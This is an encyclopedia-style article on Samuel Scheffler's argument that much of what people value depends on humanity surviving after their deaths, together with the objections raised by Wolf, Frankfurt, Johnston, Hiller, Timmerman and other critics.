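# Samuel Scheffler's collective afterlife argument and its critics

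## What did Scheffler argue, and what do his two scenarios show?

The collective afterlife argument in moral philosophy concerns how much the living depend on people who do not yet exist. It holds that many of the things people value now would lose their importance to them if they stopped believing that humanity will survive after their deaths. Samuel Scheffler (2012) presented the argument in *The Afterlife*, two Tanner Lectures he gave at the University of California, Berkeley, in March 2012. *Death and the Afterlife* (Scheffler, Frankfurt and colleagues, 2013) published these lectures with a third, on the fear of death and the drawbacks of living for ever, which Scheffler had given in Chicago in 2011. The book also includes commentaries by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny, and Scheffler's replies.

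### Whose afterlife, and whose attitudes

Scheffler's subject is the collective afterlife, which he often calls just "the afterlife". He means the continued life of other human beings after one's own death. He uses "the personal afterlife" for a person's survival of biological death, which many religions teach but he does not believe in. Nearly everyone takes the collective afterlife for granted, and he thinks this is why hardly anyone notices how much depends on it.

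Scheffler also holds that valuing something takes more than believing it is valuable, since a person can believe opera is a great art and take no interest in it. Someone who values opera believes in its worth, feels glad or upset at how it fares, thinks those feelings are deserved, and treats facts about it (such as that the local company is about to close) as reasons to act. So when Scheffler predicts that an activity would come to matter less to people, he means that they would see less reason to pursue it, care less how it went, and be less convinced of its worth.

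Scheffler makes claims about how "we" would react, a usage he borrows from David Lewis. Lewis made claims about all mankind and was ready to retreat to smaller groups if challenged. Scheffler limits his claims from the start to his own attitudes and those of whoever shares them, and he includes only people who do not expect to survive their deaths. Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, remarked that the predicted reactions are invariably Scheffler's own "writ large". That is fair, though Scheffler more or less says so himself. The drawback is that a reader who finds no such attitudes in herself has not refuted him, but only shown that she falls outside the group. The lectures leave open how many people belong to it.

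In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, John Cottingham accepted that Scheffler may set personal immortality aside, but objected that he also leaves out all religious thought about finitude. The Psalms describe a cosmos that will "wear out like a garment", and much biblical teaching about compassion and helping the distressed assumes that the end may be near, or at least that nobody knows when it will come. Scheffler draws on recent novels and films instead, and Cottingham saw some cultural impoverishment in that. If people have long lived purposefully while thinking the end might come at any time, then that thought does not by itself make a life lose its value. But many of those people also trusted in God's purposes, and often in a life to come, so their example is weak evidence of how unbelievers would react.

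### Thirty days after your death

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live out a normal life span, but a giant asteroid destroys the earth thirty days after your death. He asks how knowing this would affect the rest of your life. Cottingham's review describes the asteroid as arriving thirty years after a whole generation has died, which is a milder case because few of the people you love would be left by then to die early.

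Scheffler admits that the description is thin. He does not say how you found out or whether anyone else knows. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, explains that these gaps matter because if everybody knew and most people stopped going to work, the economy would collapse, and you would have ample reason for dread unrelated to the value of your projects. The scenario is therefore worth discussing only if the social order holds.

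Scheffler begins by claiming that few people would dismiss the asteroid as unimportant because they will already be dead. So something that happens after their deaths matters to them, and since they cannot experience it, they care about more than their own experiences. Their distress at the thought of the asteroid is itself an experience, but it is distress about the destruction of the earth, and they would have nothing to be distressed about if that destruction did not matter.

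Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, shows that a person could feel this distress while holding that only experiences have value. Such a person imagines what the last people alive will go through, as their projects fail and their friends die around them, and is horrified on their behalf. Cholbi accepts Scheffler's modest claim that we care about more than *our own* experiences, but it doesn't follow from this claim that we care about anything other than someone's experiences.

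Scheffler also thinks that hardly anyone would add up the consequences before being appalled at the prospect of human extinction. Humanity's end would mean the end of joy, love and friendship, but also of torture, genocide and pain, and he says it is not obvious which side outweighs the other. He infers that we care about more than whether the best consequences come about.

This looks like the weakest of his inferences. People who recoil without calculating may still be recoiling from what they take to be a bad result. Timmerman suggests that they may assume life is good on balance. In a note, Scheffler acknowledges this possibility, calls it not very plausible, and declines to argue against it. Cholbi adds that people do weigh outcomes once they have a decision to make. In his example, the population is falling fast because the environment is deteriorating, and we could ensure that there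 are future generations, but only ones whose lives would be barely worth living. Any reasonable person would take their misery into account. Cholbi concludes that a horrified first reaction is no evidence against consequentialism, the view that only outcomes count in judging an act, though he does not claim that his example proves consequentialism.

Scheffler thinks people would feel "profound dismay", a phrase he calls a bland understatement. Part of this dismay is grief for the people who will die. Part of it reflects what he calls our conservatism about value, since he sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it preserved. While we live, we can look after what we value. We can't do so after we die, so we make wills and bequests, and otherwise hope that what we value will survive. The asteroid would make the bequests useless and remove the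 grounds for that hope.

Cholbi distinguishes the claim that whoever values a thing wants to preserve it from the claim that whoever wants to preserve a thing values it. He finds only the second hard to deny, because someone who sincerely disputed the first would not seem to have misunderstood the word "value". He also points out that childhood may be a valuable stage of life, though it would be misguided to want to remain a child for ever. A person who cares only about good outcomes can accept the second claim, since for that person preserving a good thing is just a way of getting more of it. Scheffler's own wording allows for some of this. He says "approaching", and in the second lecture he admits that there may be special cases in which someone values a thing and does not mind whether it outlasts the moment. His claim seems right as a description of what usually goes with valuing a language,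 a friendship or a craft, but it is doubtful as a truth about the concept of valuing.

Scheffler develops the last feature at most length. Death disrupts our relationships, but he thinks it is oddly comforting to have relationships for it to disrupt. If people who know and care for you will be alive after you die, you can picture the future as a social world in which you would still have a place. It becomes "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. He calls this a personalized relation to the future. People get it from friends as well as children, and from groups and traditions, which carry values across more generations than any one person can reach. One objection is that this comfort is irrational because the friends will soon die too. Scheffler replies that it involves no false belief or error of reasoning, so it is unclear what the critic is criticizing.

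Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, names two precursors to Scheffler's argument, Hans Morgenthau and Simone de Beauvoir. Morgenthau argued in 1961 that nuclear war would rob life of meaning by destroying the works through which people hope to live on after death. Beauvoir held that a project has meaning only as a starting point that other free people may take up.

Cholbi challenges Scheffler's appeal to a personal tie to the future with the example of people whom the philosopher Galen Strawson calls Episodic. Episodics know that they are long-lived human beings, but they have little or no sense that the self they are now was there in the past or will be there later. They have no life story to complete and no wish for a place in the future world. They could still regret human extinction because they think a longer human history would contain more good. Nobody knows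 how common such people are. The possibility of such people does not show that Scheffler has misdescribed himself or those like him, but it does show that dismay at extinction is by itself poor evidence of a wish for a personal tie to the future, since people without that wish could be dismayed too.

### Cancer research

Scheffler's more distinctive claim is that the scenario would change what people do with their own lives, as well as how they feel about the future. His main example is the search for a cure for cancer. Success may be a long way off, so the asteroid would make it less likely that anyone will ever find a cure. A cure is also meant to spare great numbers of people over a long period, so even one found tomorrow would do little good if everyone were soon to die. Researchers might well lose heart. Much work in science, technology and medicine shares at least one of these features,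 as do political campaigns, the reform of institutions, building, and the protection of the environment. Scheffler also doubts that people would be as keen to have children who were sure to die within thirty days of their parents' deaths.

One natural objection is that this is unsurprising, because it is irrational to pursue a goal you know you cannot reach, and the asteroid puts the goal out of reach. Scheffler agrees, but he finds it surprising that people are so willing to work towards goals that others will reach after they are gone. Researchers cheerfully work towards a cure they do not expect to see, even though their own deaths will keep them from it as surely as the asteroid would.

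The answer shows that people care about results they will not live to see, which is enough to explain why the collective afterlife matters to a cancer researcher. It does not yet explain why it would matter to someone who spends their days playing chess, cooking or looking after an elderly parent.

Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, questions whether the doomsday case supports the claim that it matters greatly to us that there be human beings long after our deaths. He suggests that Scheffler has underestimated the importance of a good ending. A sudden collision that kills everyone is about as bad an ending as humanity could have, and people might be appalled by it without needing humanity to go on for very long. We could test this by imagining that humanity ended just as early, but peacefully. If most of the dismay then vanished, it was mainly a response to how humanity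 ended.

### A world without births

In the doomsday scenario, everyone you love who is still alive thirty days after your death is killed, and horror at that could easily hide your other reactions. Scheffler therefore turns to a gentler case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), which Alfonso Cuarón filmed in 2006. The novel is set in 2021, when no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live a full life, but no one will be left after they die. If this prospect still appals us, the reason cannot be the early deaths of people we love.

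The change from an asteroid to infertility also weakens one of Cholbi's explanations. He attributes the last generation's distress partly to the good experiences that death would take from them. An asteroid would deprive people of years they would otherwise have had, but infertility would not shorten anyone's life, so the last people would lose no more by dying than anyone does now. In the infertile world, his case has to rely on his further suggestion that the last people would have to face their own mortality in an unusually harrowing way.

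The infertility scenario plainly threatens four kinds of project. Some projects have a goal that lies in the future, such as curing cancer or making buildings safe in earthquakes. Creative work often depends on an imagined future audience, which would never exist. Many activities, above all those that are part of a tradition, are partly meant to keep certain values and practices going. And some people work for the survival and flourishing of a particular nation or community, which would die out with everyone else.

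James goes further in her novel. Her narrator, an Oxford don named Theo Faron, describes a universal boredom that settled on people like a disease once they understood that the infertility was permanent. They lost interest even in sex, and the government opened pornography shops to revive it. Faron tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but pleasure comes rarely, and when it does it feels much like pain. By his account, only the unimaginative and the extremely egotistical escape the boredom.

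Scheffler expects some readers to find this implausible, and he offers his explanation only as a possibility. We think of reading, learning and eating well as parts of a good life, but our idea of a whole human life may assume that it belongs to a chain of generations. Without later generations, we could not assume that reading a novel, studying quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal would offer the same rewards. This is the boldest claim in the first lecture and the least supported. The pleasure of a good dinner does not seem to depend on future generations, and Scheffler supports the suggestion that it might with only a tentative explanation and the example of the fictional Theo Faron.

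### The conjecture and its rivals

Scheffler's argument depends only on what he calls the afterlife conjecture, not on the dinner example. The conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, stop seeing reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. He leaves open exactly which activities. He finds the conjecture plausible and hopes his audience will too, but he stipulates that it is true rather than claiming to have proved it. Everything he builds on it in the second lecture is therefore conditional on the conjecture, including three theses about how value depends on the afterlife and a comparison with our attitude to our own deaths.

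Scheffler conjectures that people would lose heart in their own pursuits as well as regret humanity's end, and this limits the reach of Cholbi's criticism. Cholbi aims to show that people who lack Scheffler's four features would still have reason to *hope* for humanity's survival, and he succeeds. He also fairly notes that Scheffler says only that our reactions "suggest" or "support" those features. But regretting extinction because the world would contain less good does not give a person a reason to give up the piano. If people would lose heart in their own pursuits, the impersonal regret that Cholbi describes does not explain why, but something like the conservatism or the personal tie to the future that Scheffler describes might.

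Scheffler's evidence that people would lose heart is a novel and a film, and he gives James and Cuarón no authority beyond that of people who thought hard about the question and wanted audiences to believe them. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, doubts that the two works support him even so. Cuarón's film ends with the birth of a child, yet the factions go on fighting, which suggests to Hiller that the missing generations were not the main cause of the breakdown. This point is weak, because the soldiers do stop briefly in awe at the baby, and one birth in the middle of a battle would hardly restore people's confidence in the future. Hiller's observation about the novel is better, and it concerns the second of two rival explanations that Scheffler himself considers.

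The first of these is disappointed expectation. People in the infertile world grew up believing that humanity would endure and then learned otherwise, whereas we grow up knowing that we will die. Perhaps the shock crushes them, and a generation that had always known it was the last would be no more troubled by that than we are by our own mortality. Scheffler concedes that the change would be a blow, as it would be for someone who discovered only in middle age that he was not immortal. But he finds it hard to believe that lifelong knowledge would protect anyone. Such people, he thinks, might just as well lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both views are guesses. James's novel does contain a last-born generation, the Omegas, who are violent and remote, but they are also pampered and exempt from punishment, so even within the story it is hard to tell what made them that way.

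The other rival explanation is that people would dread the catastrophe out of self-interest. The youngest people in an infertile world would have nobody to look after them in old age, no working economy and no doctors. Expecting this, they might be less willing to support their elders, who would in turn do less for theirs, until the damage reached everyone. Hiller points out that in James's novel, people who know that no younger generation will care for them hoard goods for their old age, which helps to break society down. So part of the misery that Scheffler cites from the novel comes from self-interest, the cause he wants to set aside.

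Scheffler replies by imagining that well-programmed caregiver robots will keep the last generation comfortable to the end. If people dreaded the end of humanity only out of self-interest, this assurance would let them contemplate it about as calmly as they now contemplate their own deaths. Scheffler finds that "incredible", and many readers will agree. But he offers nothing further in support, and he closes the lecture by remarking that the afterlife conjecture, at any rate, supposes otherwise. He gives no argument against a reader who can imagine the last generation growing old in comfort and good spirits.

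## Would our activities lose their value if humanity were about to end?

Even if people in an infertile world would lose heart, they might be wrong to. Depressed people lose interest in things that are well worth doing, and the last generation could be making the same mistake. Scheffler begins his second lecture by separating three theses that differ on this point.

The attitudinal dependency thesis is that if we lost confidence that humanity will go on after us, many things that now matter to us would matter less. The evaluative dependency thesis is that things are valuable only if there will in fact be a collective afterlife, whatever anyone believes. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we have good reason to attach importance to things only if there will be such an afterlife.

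### A drug for the last generation

To show that we accept all three, Scheffler imagines people who have stopped valuing their activities because they believe humanity is about to end. An all-powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future and their justified belief in it, or to give them a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity will go on. Either way they get their enthusiasm back, but Scheffler thinks we would not regard the two offers as equally good. Before taking the drug, we would not expect it to make our activities valuable again, so we must think their value depends on humanity's actual survival. We would also expect to be mistaken in attaching importance to them once drugged, when they would "seem to matter to us but they wouldn't really matter to us".

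The drug example is decent evidence of what people would believe after losing their enthusiasm. But someone might refuse the drug just because they hate being deceived. A better test would be a drug that restored people's enthusiasm while leaving them aware that humanity was ending. People who saw their despair as an illness would take it. If people refused it because they thought cheerfulness would be out of place, Scheffler's reading would seem right. It is hard to be confident which they would do.

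According to Scheffler, the afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It supports the evaluative and justificatory theses indirectly, and only as theses that we tacitly accept, so both could still be false. He finds it implausible that they are false for cancer research, earthquake safety and efforts to keep a community going, but he is less sure about intellectual work. A historian, for example, might lose confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, or a political philosopher in writing another article on John Rawls's difference principle. Scheffler is tempted to say that they have discovered that the value of their work depended all along on its place in an ongoing human history, though we could also say that they are making a mistake.

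The examples don't settle whether people who lost confidence in the value of their activities would have discovered that the value was gone or would merely be demoralized, since they would lose confidence either way. Some readers will also doubt the value of another article on the difference principle even if humanity has a long future, which makes the question harder to settle.

### What would go on mattering

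Scheffler allows several exceptions, so the fairest reading of all his theses is that they apply to many things rather than everything. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance, and might gain some as a source of comfort. But friends share interests outside the friendship, and he finds it hard to predict how a friendship would fare if both people lost confidence in most of those interests.

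The collective afterlife itself would still matter to people who believed that humanity was about to end, because otherwise its loss could not devastate them. Its importance to them therefore does not depend on their believing that it will exist.

A hotel on a Monopoly square matters to the players only within the game. News of humanity's end would not make the hotel pointless, because in the relevant sense it was pointless already. Games therefore differ from pain, whose independence from the future shows how much it matters. Scheffler is not sure that people would go on playing. If games appeal to us as a rest from things that really matter, they might lose their appeal once little else mattered. Or people might cling to them as a substitute, like the characters in P. D. James's novel who lavish attention on dolls and pets because there are no babies.

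These exceptions are hard to reconcile with Scheffler's strongest claim in the lecture, that if humanity had no future, the idea of anything mattering would lose its secure place among our concepts. People who want their pain to stop, love their friends and grieve over humanity's end clearly still have the idea that things matter.

### Painting for nobody

In his commentary, Harry Frankfurt argues for many more exceptions. He says we value music, friendship and creative work at least partly for their own sake, and to that extent their value to us does not depend on what comes later. Producing a marvellous painting, novel or string quartet "may be enormously satisfying to the artist" even if nobody will be left to admire it thirty days after the artist's death. Scheffler already grants much of this about friendship, so they disagree mainly about art and scholarship.

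Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that a person can think an activity intrinsically valuable and still have no motivation to produce more of its results. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will cover the island soon after his death and before anyone finds it. Altshuler suspects that most of us would not write a response to Scheffler in that situation, though we might not like to admit it. His reason is that writing is hard work and we do it for readers. He adds that an achievement is in a sense incomplete until competent judges have recognized it.

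Altshuler sees an obvious gap in this reply. Frankfurt would have no contemporaries on the island, whereas a writer in an infertile world would have readers for decades. Part of Altshuler's answer is that approval must last for the writer to be able to tell good work from a fad. But many fads fade within a few years, so the last generation would have time to recognize them.

The reply also leaves Frankfurt free to reject the evaluative thesis if the castaway still believes that philosophy is worth doing and merely can't bring himself to write. He has then lost his motivation without philosophy losing its value, which fits the attitudinal thesis. The claim about recognition would bear on value itself, but living readers could provide that recognition.

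Timmerman imagines an artwork that would have no future audience even if humanity survived. Alice takes a commission to carve an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see her sculpture and enjoy it as much as she expected. If belonging to a continuing tradition is part of what makes a project valuable, Alice should now think less of hers, because the tradition of sculpting will die out. Timmerman thinks this would be misguided, though he accepts that reasonable people may disagree.

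The case is persuasive because nothing Alice hoped for from the evening has changed. She might still carve with less spirit, and Timmerman says he is not sure how people would react. The case therefore counts against the evaluative thesis rather than the attitudinal one. It also has little bearing on works that are supposed to last, such as a cathedral or a dictionary.

### Wolf and Alvy Singer's homework

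Susan Wolf's commentary considers how people ought to respond. She grants that the news would be disorienting at first, but she sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Timmerman reports that she also thinks people might recognize that they were all in the same position, and find solidarity with others they would not otherwise have known. Wolf can therefore accept that people would lose heart for a time while denying that their activities would have become worthless.

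Scheffler agrees that how people would react is a different question from how they should react. According to Altshuler, Scheffler grants that many projects might keep their value, and often disagrees with his critics only about how many would and how much value they would keep. But Timmerman notes that Scheffler has also expressed doubt that people would take up other projects as meaningful as those they had lost.

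Rulli (2021), in *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, makes a case similar to Wolf's against the later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, in which Scheffler again argues that the value of many present projects depends on future people. Rulli argues that an individual who will die soon can still find much value in the time that remains, and that the same could be true of humanity. Scheffler had already rejected this comparison, and Rulli defends it against his objection. The comparison does show that time can still have value when little of it is left. But a dying woman who teaches her granddaughter to play the violin can expect the playing to continue after her death, and the last generation could not.

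Rulli also discusses meliorative projects, which aim to make things better, such as curing a disease. She agrees that their usefulness depends on there being future people, but denies that this is a reason for future people to exist. A cure for cancer is valuable because people get cancer, and nobody would create patients in order to have someone to cure. If humanity died out, cancer would disappear with it, though a researcher might still mourn the wasted work. Rulli does accept that many of our activities presuppose humanity's survival and that we are already committed to it.

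Wolf's other argument starts from a joke that Scheffler takes from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. Nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. A doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. We laugh at Alvy, but Scheffler's argument implies that he might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his natural death. Wolf asks why the date should make such a difference.

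Scheffler observes that we stay calm because we believe humanity will survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period after we die, and that we do not ask it to be immortal. He is not sure that we have a reason for drawing the line there, and he says he is open to suggestions. He guesses that we don't know how to think about billions of years because we judge what matters on a far smaller scale, and the two scales are hard to reconcile.

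That is a believable account of why we stay calm, but it does not show that we are right to. It does not help the evaluative thesis either, because if the value of homework depended on humanity's future, our inability to imagine billions of years would not preserve that value. Wolf draws the opposite lesson from Alvy, who has ample time and good reason to do his homework even though the universe will end. She argues that people facing imminent extinction would likewise have time and reason to do worthwhile things. In his replies in *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler says he does not claim to have solved "the Alvy Singer problem".

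Wolf's inference works well against the idea that whatever ends is pointless, but less well for Scheffler's favourite examples, since a cure for cancer does more good if fifty generations use it than if none do. Kauppinen (2014) builds on this in *Flourishing and Finitude*. He calls the span of future generations that affects an activity's significance its meaning horizon. Cancer research might have more point if ten generations will benefit than if one will, but perhaps no more if 101 will than if 100 will. He thinks his own commitments would be unaffected if he learned that humanity would end in 3,000 years. The end of the universe lies far beyond any such horizon, but an asteroid due thirty days after your death does not. This is the sort of reason Scheffler was looking for, although someone who simply counts the people cured will not agree that the hundred-and-first generation adds nothing.

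### The last people in the scheme

In his Boston Review review of Scheffler's book, Mark Johnston argues that if the value of our lives depends on future lives, the value of all human history is threatened. He first points out that mere survival would not be enough. If humanity's future consisted of mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or people serving as docile fodder for aliens, Johnston would find it at least as demoralizing as extinction. So anyone who thinks we need humanity to have a future should also think that this future must contain some value-laden lives.

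But humanity will end, and the last people will have no successors, so on this view their lives are not value-laden. The generation before them is then not followed by any value-laden lives, so its members' lives are not value-laden either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Unless humanity lasts for ever, nobody has ever led a value-laden life. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when no new ones join. He had heard a similar claim at a dinner party, where a mother announced that nobody can flourish without children who flourish. Since the last people will be childless, her claim implies that no one has ever flourished.

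He avoids this conclusion by denying that value depends on the future in this way. In his view, eating, conversation, music, raising children and helping people in distress are good whatever happens afterwards, and so is much of what humanity has already done.

Johnston's regress depends on two assumptions. The first is that future people must lead value-laden lives and not merely exist. If existing were enough, only the last generation would fail the condition, because every earlier one has successors. Johnston is probably right that Scheffler must accept this assumption, since a hideous future would dishearten us for much the same reasons as no future. The second is that a generation without successors cannot lead value-laden lives at all. Scheffler can reject this one. He already says that friendship would keep considerable importance in an infertile world, and if the last people's lives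 contain enough of value, the regress never begins. But he must then drop the suggestion that the very idea of things mattering needs a human future, and claim only that many activities would lose some or all of their value.

Johnston's regress is about which lives have value, so it challenges the evaluative thesis. It also challenges the justificatory thesis, if people cannot be justified in attaching importance to worthless things. It has little bearing on the attitudinal thesis, because people's confidence depends on what they expect, and a generation that expects humanity to last a long time can be confident even though there will one day be a last generation. Most of us know that humanity will end and carry on with our activities anyway. This counts against a psychological version of the regress, in which the last people lose heart, their parents foresee this and lose heart too, and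 so on back through the generations. Johnston does not deny that the thought of extinction could demoralize people, but he criticizes that reaction as a "terrible mistake".

Kauppinen tries to keep a version of the evaluative thesis without the regress. He argues that many activities get their full point from a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later generations, whether or not those generations flourish. To support this, he imagines a catastrophe that destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, whom friendly animals happen to raise. Their descendants may flourish, but nothing we did will have made any difference to them, and he thinks this prospect would demoralize us almost as much as the asteroid would.

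On Kauppinen's account, the second-to-last generation can still benefit the last one, so it can lead a somewhat flourishing life, and earlier generations can do better. Value therefore declines towards the end of history, but the end does not destroy the value of all earlier lives. Kauppinen accepts that the last people's lives may be "quite meaningless", since they would have little beyond short-term pleasures and close relationships. Frankfurt and Wolf would object that he has left out music and learning, and he does not show that these would be worthless.

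### Other projects, and regret

Even if some projects would lose their value, people's lives would not necessarily be worse overall, because they could take up other projects. Timmerman calls it compensation when a person's new projects make her life at least as valuable as she had reasonably expected it to be. He thinks compensation could be available to most people, provided that society holds together, the population starts out as large as it is now, and most people learn of humanity's coming end with many years left to live.

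He points out that few people spend most of their time on projects for future generations, and that the most common jobs mainly serve people who are already alive. Extinction would also create work, for therapists among others, and free people from sacrifices they now make for their descendants, such as saving fuel. Most importantly, global poverty would remain. Timmerman believes that a person with even a moderate amount to spare can save hundreds of lives by giving it to the right charities, which is more than most cancer researchers can expect to achieve. Altshuler suggests that infertility might even make it more urgent to protect the African rhino from humans. That task would then have an end in sight, since the rhinos would need protection only until humans died out.

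Timmerman argues that imminent extinction could benefit people by leading them to fight poverty, even though they could have done so already. In Timmerman's example, a family spends years preparing to visit the Louvre, but it burns down the night before they get there. They go cycling and sightseeing instead, and have a better holiday than the one they had planned. They could have chosen that holiday all along, but they would not have, so the fire was good for them. The same might be true of a cancer researcher who turns to poverty relief. But compensation makes up for a loss, so it does not show that her research kept its value. Timmerman acknowledges that compensation would also become harder to find as the population shrank. The youngest people, who would live longest in the emptying world, would have the least of it.

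Timmerman thinks people could fittingly regret humanity's end even if it made nobody worse off, just as the family still had reason to be sorry about the Louvre. Part of the regret would be impersonal. He imagines that we have strong evidence that intelligent life will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. Then we learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before that life begins. No one has lost anything, yet it would be callous not to care, because the world will contain far less good than we had reason to expect.

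The rest of the regret would be personal. People shape their lives around goods they expect to have, and some of these are central to who they are. Someone who has turned down jobs and saved money for years so she could raise children would have made those sacrifices for nothing. She could rightly grieve that even if her life turned out better than the one she had planned.

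## Do we depend more on humanity's survival than on our own?

Scheffler's most surprising conclusion is that humanity's imminent end would threaten our ability to lead lives full of valued activity more than the prospect of our own deaths does. He limits the comparison to this one respect. He doesn't say that people in general care less about staying alive than about the species, and he grants that many are terrified of dying. Reviewers have not always kept this qualification. Srinivasan, in *After the Meteor Strike*, takes him to suggest that humanity's having a future matters to us most. Scheffler partly invites this reading, because he writes in his first lecture that the coming into existence of strangers "matters more to us than our own survival", and more even than the survival of the people we love. Most of the criticism is aimed at this bolder version.

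### Two observations about death

We all know that everyone now alive will die before very long, yet we don't treat this as a catastrophe. The infertile world differs only in having no new people, but if the afterlife conjecture is right, its inhabitants would see a catastrophe and lose heart. Scheffler concludes that the absence of future people, who have no identities yet, would do damage that the coming deaths of everyone we know do not. One objection is that the real catastrophe would be the end of society. Scheffler answers that this only redescribes the absence of new people, since nobody would die any sooner.

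Scheffler also observes that many people who expect no personal afterlife still take up projects, fall in love and grieve when things go badly. Many believers have thought that nothing would matter without such an afterlife, which they hoped would bring survival, reunion with the dead, justice for victims and some assurance that their lives have a point. Yet losing faith in heaven seems to leave people's projects and attachments mostly intact, whereas losing confidence in humanity's future would not, if Scheffler's conjecture is right. In both comparisons, we can observe how people live with their own mortality, but we have to guess how they would live with humanity's end.

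Altshuler objects that Scheffler's comparisons are unfair, partly because they set humanity's *imminent* end against our *eventual* deaths. He argues that people who learn they will die soon often abandon their projects too. This objection works against the asteroid scenario but less well against the infertility scenario, in which humanity has about as long left as its youngest members do.

His other, more serious complaint is that we chose all our projects knowing that we would die, so it is no wonder that this knowledge doesn't undermine them. The proper counterpart to the last generation would be a race of beings who believe they are immortal and suddenly learn that they are not. They might have set out to sail around the universe to find out whether it is infinite, or to record the death of every star, and the news would ruin those plans. Johnston similarly argues that we love people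 as mortals with a familiar lifespan, but don't think of the species as having one.

Johnston also warns against inferring that one thing matters more to us than another because it makes the other possible. By that reasoning, the Big Bang would matter more to us than our children. Scheffler anticipated this objection. He says we also need oxygen, but humanity's survival, unlike oxygen, matters to us in its own right, and its loss would strike us as a *reason* why other things mattered less. This answers the Big Bang example, but it does not show how much humanity's survival matters in its own right compared with the people we love.

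### Apples, oranges and a missing number

Hiller thinks the bolder claim rests on a fallacy, which he illustrates with invented numbers. Here, "long life" means that the present generation lives for as long as we expect humanity to last. There are four possible situations, depending on whether humanity has a future and whether we have long life. We now have a human future but no long life, and people in the infertile world have neither.

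| | Both | Second only | First only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long life (first) and a human future (second) | 11,000 | 10,000 | no figure | 100 |
| Apples (first) and oranges (second) | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose we have both a long life and a human future. Losing only the long life lowers the total value by 1,000, and nobody calls that a catastrophe. Losing the human future as well lowers it by another 9,900, which is catastrophic. It looks as though long life is worth 1,000 to us and the human future 9,900.

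The second row shows what is wrong with the subtraction. A traveller crosses a desert without water, carrying a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Either fruit alone will keep her alive. If the apples go bad first, she loses 10, and if the oranges then go bad, she loses 100 and dies. The same subtraction makes oranges worth ten times as much as apples. But if the oranges had gone bad first, it would have made apples worth ten times as much as oranges, because the value of each fruit depends on whether she still has the other.

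We therefore need the missing figure, the value of long life without successors. If values simply added up, it would be 1,100. But if it were 10,500, we would prefer long lives without successors to our present situation, yet still be calm about our mortality and horrified by infertility, as Scheffler describes.

One might reply that fruit is only a means to survival, whereas people matter in themselves. Hiller answers that future people are replaceable too, since nobody mourns when one group of them takes the place of another that is equally large and happy. That answer is weak, because it shows only that future people can replace one another, not that longer lives for us could replace them. Still, Scheffler's argument needs the values to add up, and he gives no reason to think they do.

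Scheffler comes close to conceding that we don't depend more on humanity's survival than on our own. He allows that people may stay engaged with life as long as they believe in either a personal or a collective afterlife, though he adds that even believers in heaven would presumably lose interest in curing cancer if humanity had no future. Their position is much like that of a traveller who can live on either apples or oranges. If she set out with no apples, she depends on her oranges, and mortals who expect no heaven may likewise depend on humanity's future. Scheffler's narrow claim can therefore survive the comparison, but it doesn't follow that these mortals would choose humanity's future over longer lives if they could have either.

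### Choosing directly

Scheffler says his arguments mainly show that we depend more on humanity's survival than on our own, not that we are more motivated to secure it. We can need something without being ready to make sacrifices for it. If this dependence surprises us, he thinks, it is more because we have overestimated our self-sufficiency than because we have overlooked our altruism.

He then calls that contrast too simple and offers a choice. You can die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or you can live longer but have everyone else die at once, leaving you to spend your remaining years as the only human on earth. Scheffler says he would take the first option without hesitating, and suspects that many in his audience would too.

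This choice sets the two goods directly against each other, so it needs no subtraction and avoids Hiller's fallacy. But the second option also brings solitude and the deaths of everyone you love. Scheffler admits that he would rather die along with everybody else than live on alone, so his preference mostly reflects how social our values are. Niko Kolodny suggested a better version to him, in which the second option lets you live to old age and humanity perishes when you do. Loneliness can't explain a preference for dying sooner in this version, but ordinary concern for the billions of people who would still die early might. The second option would isolate humanity's future only if everyone alive finished a normal life and left no successors. Some people would surely give up a year of life to prevent that, but it is much harder to say how many would give up thirty years.

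Even a clear answer would only weigh part of one life against the whole human future. Hiller asks whether we would swap our present situation for one in which the present generation lives on indefinitely and has no successors. He also varies the starting point, because people may feel differently about gains and losses. In one version, humanity has long expected to have neither indefinite life nor successors, and a kind deity offers one of them. In another, humanity has both, and a malevolent deity takes one away. Hiller suspects that most people would choose long life each time, though he concedes that some might expect it to become tedious and that his answers are also guesses.

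Johnston tries to make the choice fair to the people we love. In his first case, they are all in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them to live out normal lives, but a doomsday device will then wipe out humanity after the last of them has died. A little benevolence towards the vast number of future people might decide this choice, so he evens up the numbers in a second case. Your tribe is half of humanity, and it is infertile. If it perishes today, the other half will restore the population in about four generations, and humanity will last for perhaps three more after that. Johnston does not know what he would choose. He adds that people's predictions about themselves would probably flatter them, and that imaginary cases seem to stop being useful just when they become fair.

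### What people say when asked

Since the question is partly empirical, Hiller urges philosophers to look at social science. The evidence he cites is mixed. Economists find that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and our record on climate change suggests the same. But in some studies, people discount the distant future much as they discount later years within their own generation. Psychologists who follow Erik Erikson also report a concern for the next generation, called generativity, that tends to grow with age. Besides, what people buy may be a poor guide to their deepest values, which are Scheffler's concern.

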